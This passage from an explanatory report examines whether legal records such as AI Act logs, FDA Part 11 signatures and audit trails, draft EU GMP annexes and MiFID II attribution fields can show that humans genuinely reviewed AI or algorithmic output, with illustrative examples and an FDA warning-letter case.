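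The employment rule applies to any system that makes a decision or "facilitates human decision making", so an employer can't escape the four-year record-keeping duty by arguing that the recruiter decided. Under California's privacy rules, by contrast, a system falls outside the rules on automated decisions if a human is sufficiently involved.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply those rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without "human involvement". To count as involved, the reviewer must meet all the conditions in the first column below, which come close to a definition of substantive review.

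| What the reviewer must do or have | Records that would support it | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Know how to interpret and use the output to decide | Training on this system, with a test on sample scores | Whether the reviewer applied the training to this case |
| Review and analyse the output and any other relevant information | Documents opened, and written reasons that cite facts beyond the score | Whether the reviewer weighed those facts or added them afterwards |
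| Have authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis | Account permissions and earlier reversals | Whether managers discouraged reversals |

The condition in the second row is the hardest to prove. A recruiter who looks carefully at a red mark and nothing else has reviewed the output but not the other relevant information. To show that the recruiter met the condition, the employer would need a record of what information was available and what the recruiter opened.

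*Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*, an account of the rules by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes the necessary oversight as "substantive and documented", but neither the definition nor the rule on appeals to a human reviewer mentions documentation. Keeping such records is still sensible for a business that may have to defend itself.

The California Privacy Protection Agency originally proposed that its rules on automated decisions cover technology that "substantially facilitated" human decisions. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency said it had narrowed the definition after public comments to focus on uses without human involvement and to simplify compliance. Businesses must comply with the rules by 1 January 2027.

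When someone asks how a business used automated technology to decide about them, the business must explain how it used the output. The rules suggest that the explanation may cover the role of any person whose part fell short of "human involvement". A candid employer might write that a recruiter confirmed the score without looking at the CV. But an employer that considers its review sufficient would conclude that it isn't using the regulated technology and has no duty to answer. As a result, the applicants with most reason to doubt that a review was real may receive no explanation.

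A business that accepts that the rules apply can avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer, who must consider what they submit. An appeal can leave better evidence than the original sign-off, because a reader can compare the reply with the applicant's arguments. But this is evidence only about the appeal, and the first decision may still have been automatic. Section 7101 of the California Code of Regulations requires businesses to keep records of consumers' privacy requests and their own responses for at least 24 months. A ticket with the dates and the nature of the request and response can be enough, without any account of a reviewer's analysis.

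### Who can demand the records

Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a competent authority can access a provider's logs by making a reasoned request, as far as the provider controls them. Article 26(12) gives deployers a more general duty to cooperate with authorities in any action concerning the system. It doesn't mention logs, but an authority investigating the hiring software would have a strong case for asking for them. On request, police must give the market surveillance and data protection authorities their documentation of each after-the-fact identification, except for sensitive operational data.

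These articles give the rejected candidate no right to the log, because he is not an authority. He can complain to an authority, but the log may be deleted before it investigates. Even if it investigates in time, it must keep what it obtains from a provider confidential, so he may learn its conclusion without seeing the evidence.

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, courts can order defendants to disclose relevant evidence at their disposal. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A person seeking compensation must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was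 defective, but the defendant can rebut this presumption.

Suppose a hospital's software recommends a dose, a nurse approves it, and the patient is injured. The patient sues the manufacturer, which refuses to disclose its log of recommendations. The court presumes that the software was defective, but the patient still has to prove the injury and that the defect caused it, though the directive has further presumptions for this. The court does not know whether the nurse reviewed the dose before approving it. The directive is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, and the hospital would not normally be a defendant merely because it used the software, so its failure to produce the nurse's records would not trigger the presumption.

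The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it covers only some kinds of harm: death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes; and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not create liability on their own, which rules out most claims over a refused loan or job. Applicants must rely on other laws and on their national courts' ordinary disclosure rules. In the United States, where those rules are broad, litigation has brought out internal documents about how the health insurer Cigna denied claims.

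### Whether a missing log should count against its holder

The directive penalises a defendant that refuses to disclose evidence it has. A manufacturer that deleted its log on schedule has nothing to disclose, so the presumption for non-disclosure would probably not apply. Claimants generally have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so a log kept for six months could easily be deleted before they do.

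One remedy would be to let courts count a missing log against the organisation that should have kept it. The organisation, not the applicant, chose the software and set the deletion schedule. Without some consequence, an employer whose recruiters approve everything unread does better by losing the log than by producing it. EU discrimination law already allows something similar. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to information about the person hired, but that a court could consider the employer's refusal to give any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

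The main objection to treating a missing log as evidence of a nominal review is that logs also go missing for innocent reasons. A small firm may never have changed a default setting, or may have lost access when it changed vendors. The strength of the evidence depends on how often this happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the relevant log is missing at 30% of employers with nominal reviews and 20% of employers with real ones. The likelihood ratio in favour of a nominal review is then 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5, which raises a 50% probability to 60%. Among large banks with dedicated compliance staff, perhaps only 2% of those with real reviews would lose a log. If the other figure stayed at 30%, the ratio would be 15 and the probability about 94%.

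A court might want to encourage firms to keep logs, even where a missing log proves little about the case at hand. A rebuttable presumption against a firm without logs would do this, while allowing a small employer to produce a recruiter's notes or emails instead. But a firm that carelessly loses its log may have no notes either, and would then lose even if its recruiter had read the application carefully.

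The circumstances in which a log was lost can often help a court decide what to infer from its absence. If the employer deleted the log after receiving a complaint, the court should draw a strong inference against the employer. Deleting it in the third month, before any complaint, would normally breach the AI Act, but it is weaker evidence that the review was nominal because carelessness explains the deletion just as well. If the employer deleted the log in the seventh month under a published schedule, the court should be slow to draw any inference, since data protection law may have required the deletion. If only the vendor ever held the log, the case for blaming the employer is weak unless the employer could have secured access in its contract.

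Even a well-designed presumption would reward employers for keeping logs rather than for reviewing applications well. An employer could satisfy it by keeping, for years, a complete record of a recruiter opening each file and clicking "reject". Employers might also store far more about applicants than they need, so any such rule would have to specify which records count and when employers may delete them.

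## Electronic signatures and audit trails under FDA 21 CFR Part 11

When an employee of a US drug manufacturer signs an electronic record, the signature must include its meaning, such as "review" or "approval". This rule is in Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 1997. A sign-off under Part 11 can therefore contain an express claim that a person reviewed the document, and an employee who signs such a claim without reading the document has made a false statement. By contrast, a recruiter who clicks "reject" need not state whether they carefully reviewed the application or glanced at a score.

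### Which records Part 11 covers

Part 11 sets out when FDA will treat electronic records and signatures as generally equivalent to paper records and handwritten signatures. The current text, eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), applies to electronic records that other FDA regulations require and to those that companies submit to the agency under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act or the Public Health Service Act. It doesn't apply to paper documents sent electronically, such as by fax, or to the records that several food safety rules require.

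Those other regulations determine which records a company must have. For drug makers, they are mainly the current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) rules, which cover areas such as testing, production records and the approval of specifications. Part 11 governs how staff may keep and sign such records on a computer. It contains no standard for how carefully a reviewer must read them.

The company controls the records, but FDA can inspect and copy them. The company must keep each audit trail at least as long as the record it concerns, so it can't delete the history of a specification while it still has to keep the specification. The AI Act protects the clerk's entries in the loan example less well, because a bank could arguably delete them after a month. Part 11 gives patients no right to see these records.

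### One specification, from draft to approval

Suppose a company makes a medicated skin cream. The specification for the cream lists the tests that each batch must pass and the limits for each test. A scientist asks an AI agent to draft it, and the draft leaves out a test for harmful microbes. The company's document system might then contain these entries, which are invented:

```
2026-11-09 09:02:11  user=scientist-12  action=CREATE  record=SPEC-417
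2026-11-09 09:31:40  user=scientist-12  action=MODIFY  record=SPEC-417  field=strength_limit  old=90-110%  new=95-105%
2026-11-09 09:33:05  user=scientist-12  action=SIGN    record=SPEC-417  name=Dana Ruiz       meaning=AUTHORSHIP
2026-11-10 16:20:18  user=quality-03    action=SIGN    record=SPEC-417  name=Grace Okafor    meaning=REVIEW
2026-11-10 16:41:52  user=quality-01    action=SIGN    record=SPEC-417  name=Paul Lindqvist  meaning=APPROVAL
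2026-11-10 16:41:53  user=quality-01    action=MODIFY  record=SPEC-417  field=status  old=DRAFT  new=EFFECTIVE
```

| Step | Entry | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent writes a draft in a separate program | None | That an AI wrote any of the text |
| Ruiz pastes the draft into the document system and saves it | `CREATE` | How much of the text is her own |
| Ruiz narrows the limit for the cream's strength | `MODIFY`, with both values | Why she changed it |
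| Ruiz signs as author | `SIGN`, authorship | Whether she checked the rest of the draft |
| Okafor opens the draft, or doesn't | None | Whether she read it, and for how long |
| Okafor signs as reviewer | `SIGN`, review | What she compared it with |
| Lindqvist approves it and it takes effect | `SIGN`, approval, then `MODIFY` | Whether he read it or relied on Okafor's signature |

The `CREATE` and `MODIFY` entries come from section 11.10(e), which requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time of operators' entries and of actions that create, modify or delete records. Changes must not obscure previously recorded information, so the old strength limit stays visible beside the new one.

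The first entry is accurate, because Ruiz did create the record in this system, but a reader could wrongly conclude that she wrote the specification. Part 11 has no express rule on recording how much of a document a machine produced. The exchange with the AI agent would fall under Part 11 only if some FDA regulation required the company to keep it, which seems doubtful for an early draft in a separate program.

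Section 11.50 requires each signature to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. All three must appear whenever someone displays or prints the record, so an inspector who reads the specification will see Okafor's claim to have reviewed it.

Under section 11.70, the company must link each signature to its record so that nobody can remove it or copy it to another record "by ordinary means", such as by pasting Okafor's signature into next year's version. The link identifies the version she signed, which may differ from the version she read. If Ruiz had emailed her the draft at 09:10, before narrowing the strength limit, Okafor could have read that copy carefully and then signed a document containing a limit she had never seen.

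Sections 11.100 to 11.300 cover signers' identity. Each electronic signature must belong to one person, whose identity the company must verify before assigning the signature. The company must also certify to FDA that it intends its electronic signatures to be as legally binding as handwritten ones. Unless a signature uses biometrics, such as a fingerprint, it needs at least two components, such as a user code and a password. The company must keep these codes and passwords secure, check or change them periodically, and detect attempts at unauthorised use.

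The controls must also ensure that using another person's signature requires the collaboration of at least two people. This makes secret impersonation difficult, but it can't prevent people from cooperating. If Okafor gave her password to an assistant or an AI agent, either could sign and the trail would show Okafor as the signer. That would break the rule that only the genuine owner may use a signature, but the entry at 16:20:18 would look exactly as it does now.

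### Unlogged reading and signing in series

Section 11.10(e) requires the audit trail to record actions that create, modify or delete a record, so the trail doesn't have to show when someone opens or reads one. The loan log in the earlier example had a `CASE_OPENED` line, but a trail that contains only what Part 11 requires first shows the reviewer at signing.

Part 11 also makes it quick to sign many records together. When someone signs several records during one continuous period of system access, only the first signing needs all the signature components. Each later signing needs at least one component that only the signer can use. Okafor, for example, could enter her user code and password for the first record and only her password for each record after that.

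Suppose a reviewer has thirty AI-drafted specifications to sign. If each signature after the first takes five seconds, she can sign all thirty as reviewed in about two and a half minutes. Part 11 sets no minimum interval between signatures.

The timestamps would make such a series easy to notice. But Okafor might reasonably have spent Monday and Tuesday reading all thirty drafts and left the signing until the end, or she might have opened none of them. If the system recorded only what Part 11 requires, both would leave the same trail, so by Janssen's criterion no expert could use it to determine whether she had read them.

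The rule on later signatures suits its purpose of stopping impersonation. Someone who proved her identity a few seconds ago doesn't need to prove it again in full, and repeating the password guards against a colleague who sits down at her unlocked computer. Carelessness is a different risk, and AI agents can increase it. When scientists had to write every specification themselves, a reviewer was unlikely to receive thirty in one afternoon. Agents can write that many, but the reviewer has no more time to read them than before.

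Section 11.10(f) calls for checks that enforce the permitted order of steps, where appropriate. A company could go beyond the minimum and use such a check to block a signature until the reviewer had opened every page of a specification. A signature in the audit trail would then show that the reviewer had opened the whole specification, though they could still have scrolled to the end without reading it.

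### What a signature proves and what it asserts

If the company has protected its passwords, Okafor's signature is good evidence that she signed SPEC-417 at 16:20:18 and accepted responsibility as its reviewer. The audit trail confirms that she claimed to have reviewed it, but it contains no independent observation of the review.

Her assertion still has some value, because she can be punished for making it falsely. Part 11 requires written policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their signatures, to deter falsification. The other controls are meant to make it hard for her to deny having signed. If she signed "review" without opening the document, her employer could discipline or dismiss her. She might also have committed a crime, since US law punishes people who knowingly make materially false statements in matters within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The bank's clerk,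 by contrast, could truthfully say that clicking "approve" was not a claim to have read the file.

A signature marked "review" has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the clerk's click. The threat of punishment changes the prior odds instead, because it affects how many people sign without reviewing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 100 signatures at a company follow a real review. If fear of punishment led 30 of the other 50 signers to read the document first, 80 of every 100 signatures would follow a real review. A reader who knew this could start from odds of 4 to 1 that a document was reviewed, instead of even odds.

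The size of the effect depends on whether signers expect to be caught. With no record of reading, Okafor may reasonably think nobody will find out. It can also be hard to prove that a signer's claim of review is false, because Part 11 doesn't define "review" and someone who skimmed the specification for a minute may sincerely believe she reviewed it.

The company can reduce this uncertainty by stating in its procedures that a reviewer's signature means she compared each limit with the supporting data and checked the list of tests against the regulations. Okafor would then be lying about specific acts if she signed without doing them, and an investigator could ask her about each one. The missing microbe test would also be evidence against her, though even a careful reviewer sometimes overlooks an omission.

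### When other records contradict a signature

The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) reported that since 2014 FDA had issued a growing number of warning letters about data integrity, meaning whether records are complete, accurate and trustworthy. In the cases described in those letters, people had signed batch records (the production history of each batch) without doing the review, and had recorded activities that never took place. Some companies had also switched off their audit trails, which shows that the organisation under inspection controls the software that produces the evidence.

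Other records related to the same act can expose a false signature. Suppose a supervisor's signature records that she checked the weighing of an ingredient at 02:15, but the factory's gate log shows that she left at 22:40 and the balance stored no weighings between midnight and 04:00. The gate log alone might be wrong, because people follow colleagues through doors without using their badges. But the balance is unlikely to have also failed to record a weighing that night, so the signature is probably false.

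This method suits work that requires a person to be in a certain place or use a certain instrument, but reading a specification requires neither. If Okafor was in the building on Tuesday afternoon, the gate log doesn't show whether she reviewed the specification carefully or not at all. Records of her computer sessions and the documents she opened are the most likely to contradict her. If the company doesn't keep them, there may be nothing to check her signature against.

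### Purolea Cosmetics Lab

FDA did not rely on signatures or audit trails in its best-documented case of unreviewed AI documents. Investigators visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, from 28 to 30 October 2025. FDA issued its warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April 2026.

Purolea told the investigators that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which are the standard instructions for making a product. FDA wrote that a company using AI this way must review the documents to make sure they are accurate and comply with CGMP. It found that Purolea had failed to do so and cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a company's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting specifications and procedures that affect a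 drug's quality.

FDA also described "overreliance" on AI. Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which establishes that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product of the right quality. When the investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

This reply is stronger evidence than a short reading time would have been, because people who don't know that process validation is compulsory can't notice that an AI-written procedure lacks it, however long they spend reading. If someone at Purolea had signed every document as reviewed, a perfect Part 11 system would have recorded the signer's name, the time and the stated meaning of each signature, but the investigators would still have needed to ask what that person knew.

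Purolea's problems went well beyond the AI documents. Investigators saw insects and filth in the factory. The company had released products without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The letter doesn't cite Part 11. A better-run company would probably have orderly signatures and employees who know about process validation, so this case shows little about how FDA would detect nominal sign-offs at such a company.

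Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. FDA told the company that if it resumed production and used AI for CGMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The company could document each clearance with an electronic signature under Part 11. An inspector would then have to find out whether the signer had actually reviewed the output.

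### What reviewers of an audit trail look for

FDA's nonbinding guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP*, finalised in December 2018, covers how often companies should review audit trails. If a CGMP regulation sets how often data must be reviewed, for instance before each batch is released, the company should review the associated audit trail just as often, according to Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance in Response to Continued Lapses* (2018). If no regulation sets a frequency, the company should choose one based on its knowledge of the process and a risk assessment, according to ECA Academy's *FDA Data Integrity and Compliance with CGMP Guidance for Industry finalised*.

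The person who generated the data should not review the audit trail. In ECA Academy's *Responsibilities for the Audit Trail (Review)*, experts from industry and inspectorates explain that a colleague from the same department normally does it. This separation makes it harder for someone to hide a change, but the review also ends in a sign-off, which the colleague can give without looking at the trail.

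Audit trail review is good at finding suspicious changes, such as a failed test result that someone deleted and replaced, but much less suited to finding documents that people approved without reading. A colleague who examined the trail for SPEC-417 might ask Ruiz why she narrowed the strength limit, but nothing in it would prompt them to ask about the missing microbe test, because no entry concerns it.

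An AI draft that three people signed without reading may have an audit trail that shows only its creation and their signatures, while a draft they had argued over and corrected would have many more entries. A company that treated every change as a warning sign could therefore direct its checks at the documents that people had read most carefully. It would do better to treat an absence of edits as a reason to look at the document itself, although an excellent draft may need none.

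### Europe's draft rules on computer systems

The EU is revising Annex 11 of its good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines, which is its counterpart to Part 11, and adding an Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) prepared both with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of medicines inspectorates. Consultation on the drafts ran from July to October 2025. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending the final texts to the European Commission. *Final Minutes* (EMA, 2026), from a June meeting, gives early 2027 as the publication date for Annex 22. The wording may change until then.

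The draft in PIC/S's *Annex 11* would leave more evidence of what a reviewer did than Part 11 requires.

| Subject | Part 11 | Draft Annex 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a record | No express rule | Arguably logged, as a "manual user interaction" |
| Reason for changing a value | No express rule | The system asks for it and records it |
| Times of login and logout | No express rule | The system logs them |
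| Later signatures in a series | At least one component that only the signer can use | Password or biometrics; a PIN or the earlier login is not enough |
| Change to a signed record | No express rule, but the signature must stay linked to its record | The system prevents it, or the record then appears unsigned |

For systems in which users can alter data or sign records, the draft calls for an audit trail that logs "all manual user interactions". Read literally, this would include opening a specification. But the draft's detailed list of what the trail should contain concerns changes, and its glossary defines an audit trail in terms of creating, modifying and deleting records. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that only these actions need logging, so it would be useful for the final text to settle the point.

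The login times could help even if the narrower meaning prevails. Suppose Okafor signed thirty specifications in a four-minute session, her first since the drafts arrived. She could not have read them in the document system. She might have read printed copies, and an investigator could ask to see her notes on them.

The draft also requires users who acknowledge a critical alarm to add a comment explaining why. It has no similar requirement for reviewers who sign. The system only has to make clear that they are signing and, where applicable, prompt for the signature's meaning. An operator who acknowledged a critical alarm about a mixing tank's temperature would therefore have to give a reason, but Okafor could approve the specification for the tank's contents without giving one.

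### Annex 22 and the monitored reviewer

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* deals more directly with human review of AI output. It covers AI models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, it allows only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input, and it states that generative AI should not be used. When generative AI is used for non-critical work, qualified staff should always be responsible for making sure that its outputs suit their purpose.

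Whether an AI agent could draft SPEC-417 under these rules is debatable. A missing microbe test can lead to the sale of contaminated cream, which suggests a direct impact on patients. The company could answer that the impact is indirect because the draft has no effect until people approve it. But if Okafor and Lindqvist sign without reading, whatever the AI wrote goes straight into production. The exclusion may also be relaxed, because responses to the 2025 consultation suggested support for permitting generative AI, and EMA organised a workshop in June and July 2026 to gather evidence on the guidance.

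Two clauses apply when a company has tested a model less thoroughly because the model advises a human operator. Under clause 3.3, the company should describe the operator's responsibility and monitor their training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the company should also keep records of the process. Depending on the risk and how much the model has been tested, this may mean reviewing or testing every output under a set procedure.

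The duty to monitor performance is more demanding than anything in Part 11 about signatures. To meet it, a company needs some measure of whether the operator's decisions are right, not just proof that the operator signed each time. That measure could come from a second inspection of a sample or from tests with planted errors. However, the draft doesn't specify what the records of human review should contain, and a company that has fully tested its model could argue that neither clause applies.

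A case from a consultant suggests why measuring performance matters even when people read what they approve. In his column *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, 4 November 2026), Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company whose AI tool proposed risk ratings for deviations (departures from the normal manufacturing process). The quality team approved every rating. A periodic review then compared several months of ratings by site and found that one site had never received a "high" rating.

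The tool was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It relied on words such as "sterile" and gave low or medium ratings when they were absent, including to some deviations that deserved a high one. This is the account of one compliance consultant, Bhandari, who doesn't name the client. The account is believable because each rating had looked plausible to the person approving it. An auditor who checked any single approval would have found a name, a time and a rating that looked reasonable.

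## Naming the person or the algorithm behind a trade under MiFID II

EU trading rules require an investment firm to tell a regulator which person or algorithm was responsible for a decision to buy or sell shares, bonds or other financial instruments. This applies when the firm trades for itself or for a client whose money it manages. Neither the AI Act nor Part 11 requires such a direct statement of who decided. A Part 11 signature includes the name of the person who approved a document but has no field for the software that drafted it.

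MiFID II records have attribution fields, which name the person or algorithm held responsible for a decision. Each field holds only one code, so if an algorithm suggests a trade and a trader approves it, the firm has to choose which of them to name.

### When trading counts as algorithmic

Article 4 of MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with "limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues, and systems that confirm or process orders without determining any of these parameters.

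Under MiFID II, a trader who chooses a share and lets software pick the moment to buy is trading algorithmically. The classification is less clear when software fills in the share, price and quantity and a trader clicks to confirm. The algorithm determined every parameter, so the click looks like limited intervention. A trader who checked the order against her own analysis, and was ready to refuse it, arguably intervened more. The definition of algorithmic trading gives no test for distinguishing her from a trader who clicked without looking.

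*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, distinguishes two kinds of algorithm. Investment decision algorithms determine which instrument to buy or sell. After that decision, order execution algorithms generate the orders and submit them to one or more venues.

### Three records of one order

A regulatory technical standard (RTS) is a set of detailed rules that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) drafts and the European Commission adopts. Since January 2018, three of these standards have required separate records of who was responsible for an order.

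| Standard | Record | Who holds it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 22 | Transaction report | The national regulator, which receives it from the firm | Completed trades |
| RTS 24 | Venue's order record | The operator of the exchange or other trading venue | All orders, including those that never lead to a trade |
| RTS 6 | Firm's own order record | The firm, for five years | Every order from a firm that trades by algorithm at high frequency |

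RTS 22, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), has a field for the person or algorithm behind the investment decision (field 57) and another for the one behind the execution (field 59). Venues must record both under Article 2 of RTS 24, *Identification of the relevant parties*, but only for people and algorithms within the venue's member firms. If a fund manager sends an order through a broker, the venue's record will not show who at the fund manager chose the share.

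A firm has less control over a transaction report than a bank has over its loan log, because the regulator holds a copy. If the firm wanted to name a different trader after a scandal, it would have to make a correction that the regulator would see. The firm must also check its reports regularly against its own trading records and promptly notify the regulator of any error it finds. RTS 22 gives the firm's clients no right to see the reports.

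An investigator can compare the three records and would have reason to ask questions if they didn't match. Agreement proves less, because all three codes come from the same firm. If the firm's order system attaches the wrong trader to an order, the error can pass into every record.

Venues also depend on their members to supply the codes. In a consultation that ESMA summarised in 2025, some respondents suggested letting venues enter "EMPTY" when a firm had not sent a code in time and "INVALID" when the code was wrong.

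### What goes into fields 57 and 59

Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that decided to buy or sell an instrument. Field 59 identifies the one that determined the conditions of execution, such as which venue to use or which other firm to send the order to. ESMA's guidelines for firms, *Transaction reporting, order record keeping and clock synchronisation under MiFID II* (2016), explain how to fill in both fields.

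| Situation | Field 57 | Field 59 |
|---|---|---|
| The firm trades on its own account | Person or algorithm | Person or algorithm |
| The firm manages a client's money at its own discretion | Person or algorithm | Person or algorithm |
| The client chooses the investment and the firm, as an intermediary, decides how to execute it | Empty | Person or algorithm |
| The client also specifies the details of the trade, including the venue | Empty | `NORE` |

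Firms also use `NORE` when someone else outside the firm decides on the execution, such as an employee of another company in the same group. If field 57 is empty and field 59 contains `NORE`, then for reporting purposes nobody at the firm made the investment decision or the execution decision.

The first row includes some trades that a client started. If a client asks a dealer for bonds and the dealer sells them from its own stock, the dealer is risking its own money, so under the guidelines it counts as having made an investment decision and must fill in field 57. The person it names may only have agreed to the client's request.

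In the third row, the client counts as the decision-maker even if the firm recommended the investment. Suppose an online adviser's algorithm recommends a fund, and the client taps "accept" without reading the explanation. If the adviser's firm then buys the fund as an intermediary, it leaves field 57 empty. The report contains no trace of the recommendation, even though the algorithm selected the investment and the client's approval was nominal. This makes sense for a regulator interested in whose money was at stake and who gave the order, but it also means that many clients could follow an algorithm's advice without the algorithm ever appearing in field 57.

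For a person, the code consists of the country of nationality followed by a national identifier, such as a tax or passport number, or a combination of name and date of birth. The report also gives the country of the branch that supervises that person. For an algorithm, the firm assigns a code of up to 50 characters, which must meet three conditions:

- It is unique to the set of code or trading strategy that makes up the algorithm, whatever instruments or markets the algorithm trades.
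- The firm uses it consistently for that algorithm or version.
- It is unique over time, so the firm can't give a retired algorithm's code to a new one.

These conditions let a regulator follow one algorithm across many markets. If share purchases reported under the same algorithm code keep occurring shortly before takeover announcements, the pattern will show up even when each purchase looks harmless. But the code doesn't describe what the algorithm does, and a transaction report that names an algorithm leaves out the supervising branch.

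The conditions also leave some doubt about when an algorithm has changed enough to need a new code. A firm that retrains a machine-learning model every night may run the same program with different learned values each day. It could plausibly argue that the trading strategy is unchanged and keep the same code. Two trades with that code might then come from models that would have made different decisions from the same inputs.

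### Choosing who was "primarily responsible"

When a person and an algorithm are both involved in executing a trade, Article 9(4) of RTS 22 requires the firm to determine which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. Article 8(2) has a similar rule for investment decisions, but it mentions only decisions that several people share, not those that a person shares with an algorithm.

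ESMA's guidelines partly fill this gap. Under them, firms should enter the algorithm's code in field 57 when the algorithm is "primarily responsible" for the investment decision, which implies that a person may have had a smaller part in it.

The EU's later rules for crypto-asset firms expressly cover investment decisions that involve both a person and an algorithm. Springlex's *Identification of person or computer algorithm within the crypto-asset service provider* (2025) reproduces the relevant article, which requires the firm to record whichever of the two had primary responsibility. The drafters evidently recognised that people and algorithms make these decisions together, but they required firms to record only one of them.

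One good reason to make firms set their criteria beforehand is that a firm that could choose after each trade would be tempted to name the algorithm whenever a trade looked suspicious, or a junior trader who had since left. Fixed criteria also make a firm's reports comparable with one another. An investigator who has one name can ask the firm who else was involved. The European Commission justifies both fields in RTS 22's recitals by the need to detect market abuse, and a reliable starting point may be enough for that.

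The code is weak evidence of human review because criteria that a firm wrote in January can't reflect how carefully a trader examined an order in June, unless they refer to something the firm's systems can detect. The regulator also needs the criteria to interpret the code, and the transaction report doesn't contain them.

### Four purchases of the same share

Suppose a firm buys 10,000 shares in a manufacturer on its own account on four occasions. Moreau is a trader, SIGNAL-7 is an investment decision algorithm and EXEC-12 is an order execution algorithm. All three are invented.

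| Purchase | What happened | Field 57 | Field 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human | Moreau picks the share, venue and price and enters the order by hand | Moreau | Moreau |
| Human decision, algorithmic execution | Moreau picks the share; EXEC-12 splits the order and chooses venues and times | Moreau | EXEC-12 |
| Approved signal | SIGNAL-7 proposes the purchase, Moreau clicks "approve", EXEC-12 buys the shares | Moreau or SIGNAL-7 | EXEC-12 |
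| Fully automated | SIGNAL-7 starts the purchase and EXEC-12 carries it out, with no approval | SIGNAL-7 | EXEC-12 |

The second purchase already involves some judgement by the firm. Moreau may have told EXEC-12 to finish by three o'clock and pay no more than €20 a share. Those are conditions of execution, so she would have had a part in the execution. The firm would probably still name EXEC-12, because it needed no help once she had started it. ESMA describes an algorithm in this context as a system that executes transactions automatically without human intervention.

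When Moreau approves a signal from SIGNAL-7, the firm's criteria determine which of them it names. One firm might name Moreau on the grounds that whoever can stop an order is primarily responsible for it, while another might name SIGNAL-7 because it selected the share. Both positions are defensible, so two firms with identical software and equally careful traders could give the same regulator opposite answers.

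If the firm names Moreau for the approved signal, the attribution fields match those of the second purchase, in which she chose the share herself, so by Janssen's criterion they can't establish whether an algorithm proposed the trade. If the firm names SIGNAL-7, the fields match those of the fully automated purchase, in which nobody could have refused, so by the same criterion they can't establish whether a person approved the trade.

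The report also doesn't show how carefully Moreau reviewed the order. It gives the time of the trade but not when the signal reached her screen or when she clicked. A firm that always names the approver will enter her code whether she spent ten minutes on the company's accounts or approved the order while talking to a colleague. So her code, like the bank clerk's click, has a likelihood ratio of 1 on whether the review was real.

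A firm could write better criteria, for example by naming Moreau only if she opened the analysis behind the signal before approving the order, and naming SIGNAL-7 otherwise. Her code would then be some evidence that she really reviewed the order, like the opened bank statements in the loan example, but it would lose that value if traders learned to open the analysis every time without reading it. RTS 22 doesn't appear to forbid such a rule, but a firm has little reason to adopt one that might show regulators how often its staff approve orders without opening the analysis.

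Recording both codes would be a simpler improvement. A report that listed SIGNAL-7 as the proposer and Moreau as the approver would distinguish all four purchases, but it would still not show whether she had thought about the order.

### Whether a manager can be the responsible person

Before the reports began, Erdly (2017) asked on an industry forum, in *Investment and Execution Decision Maker*, how other firms interpreted the "person responsible". His own firm had been trying to identify the person who booked each order and the trader who executed it. He had heard hints that other firms would name someone much further from the trade, either a head of trading or a chief investment officer. That would make it much easier to collect the personal data that the reports require.

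Two other participants were more cautious about execution. Hanno Klein suggested that only the investment decision could be attributed to senior management, because the rules don't use the word "decision" for execution. Silvano Stagni read the rules similarly, and thought the person responsible for execution was whoever actually organised it. Erdly replied to Klein that the key word in both fields was "responsible", and that a head of trading is responsible for everything the team executes.

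Stagni's reading of the execution field seems right, and the same reasoning limits who can appear in field 57. Although both field descriptions use the word "responsible", Article 8 applies to a person who "makes the investment decision", and Article 9 to one who determines the venue or other conditions. A head of trading who never saw an order did neither. The firm may choose the person with primary responsibility only from among those who took the decision. That could be a chief investment officer who chairs the committee that chose the share, but being the trader's superior isn't enough.

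The forum discussion shows what a few practitioners were considering in May 2017, not what firms later reported. If a firm named its head of trading on every report, the field would hold the same code for a desk of twenty traders, and a regulator could not use it to find the one who was trading on inside information. The field would also suggest that the head of trading had decided each trade, when they might not have looked at any of them.

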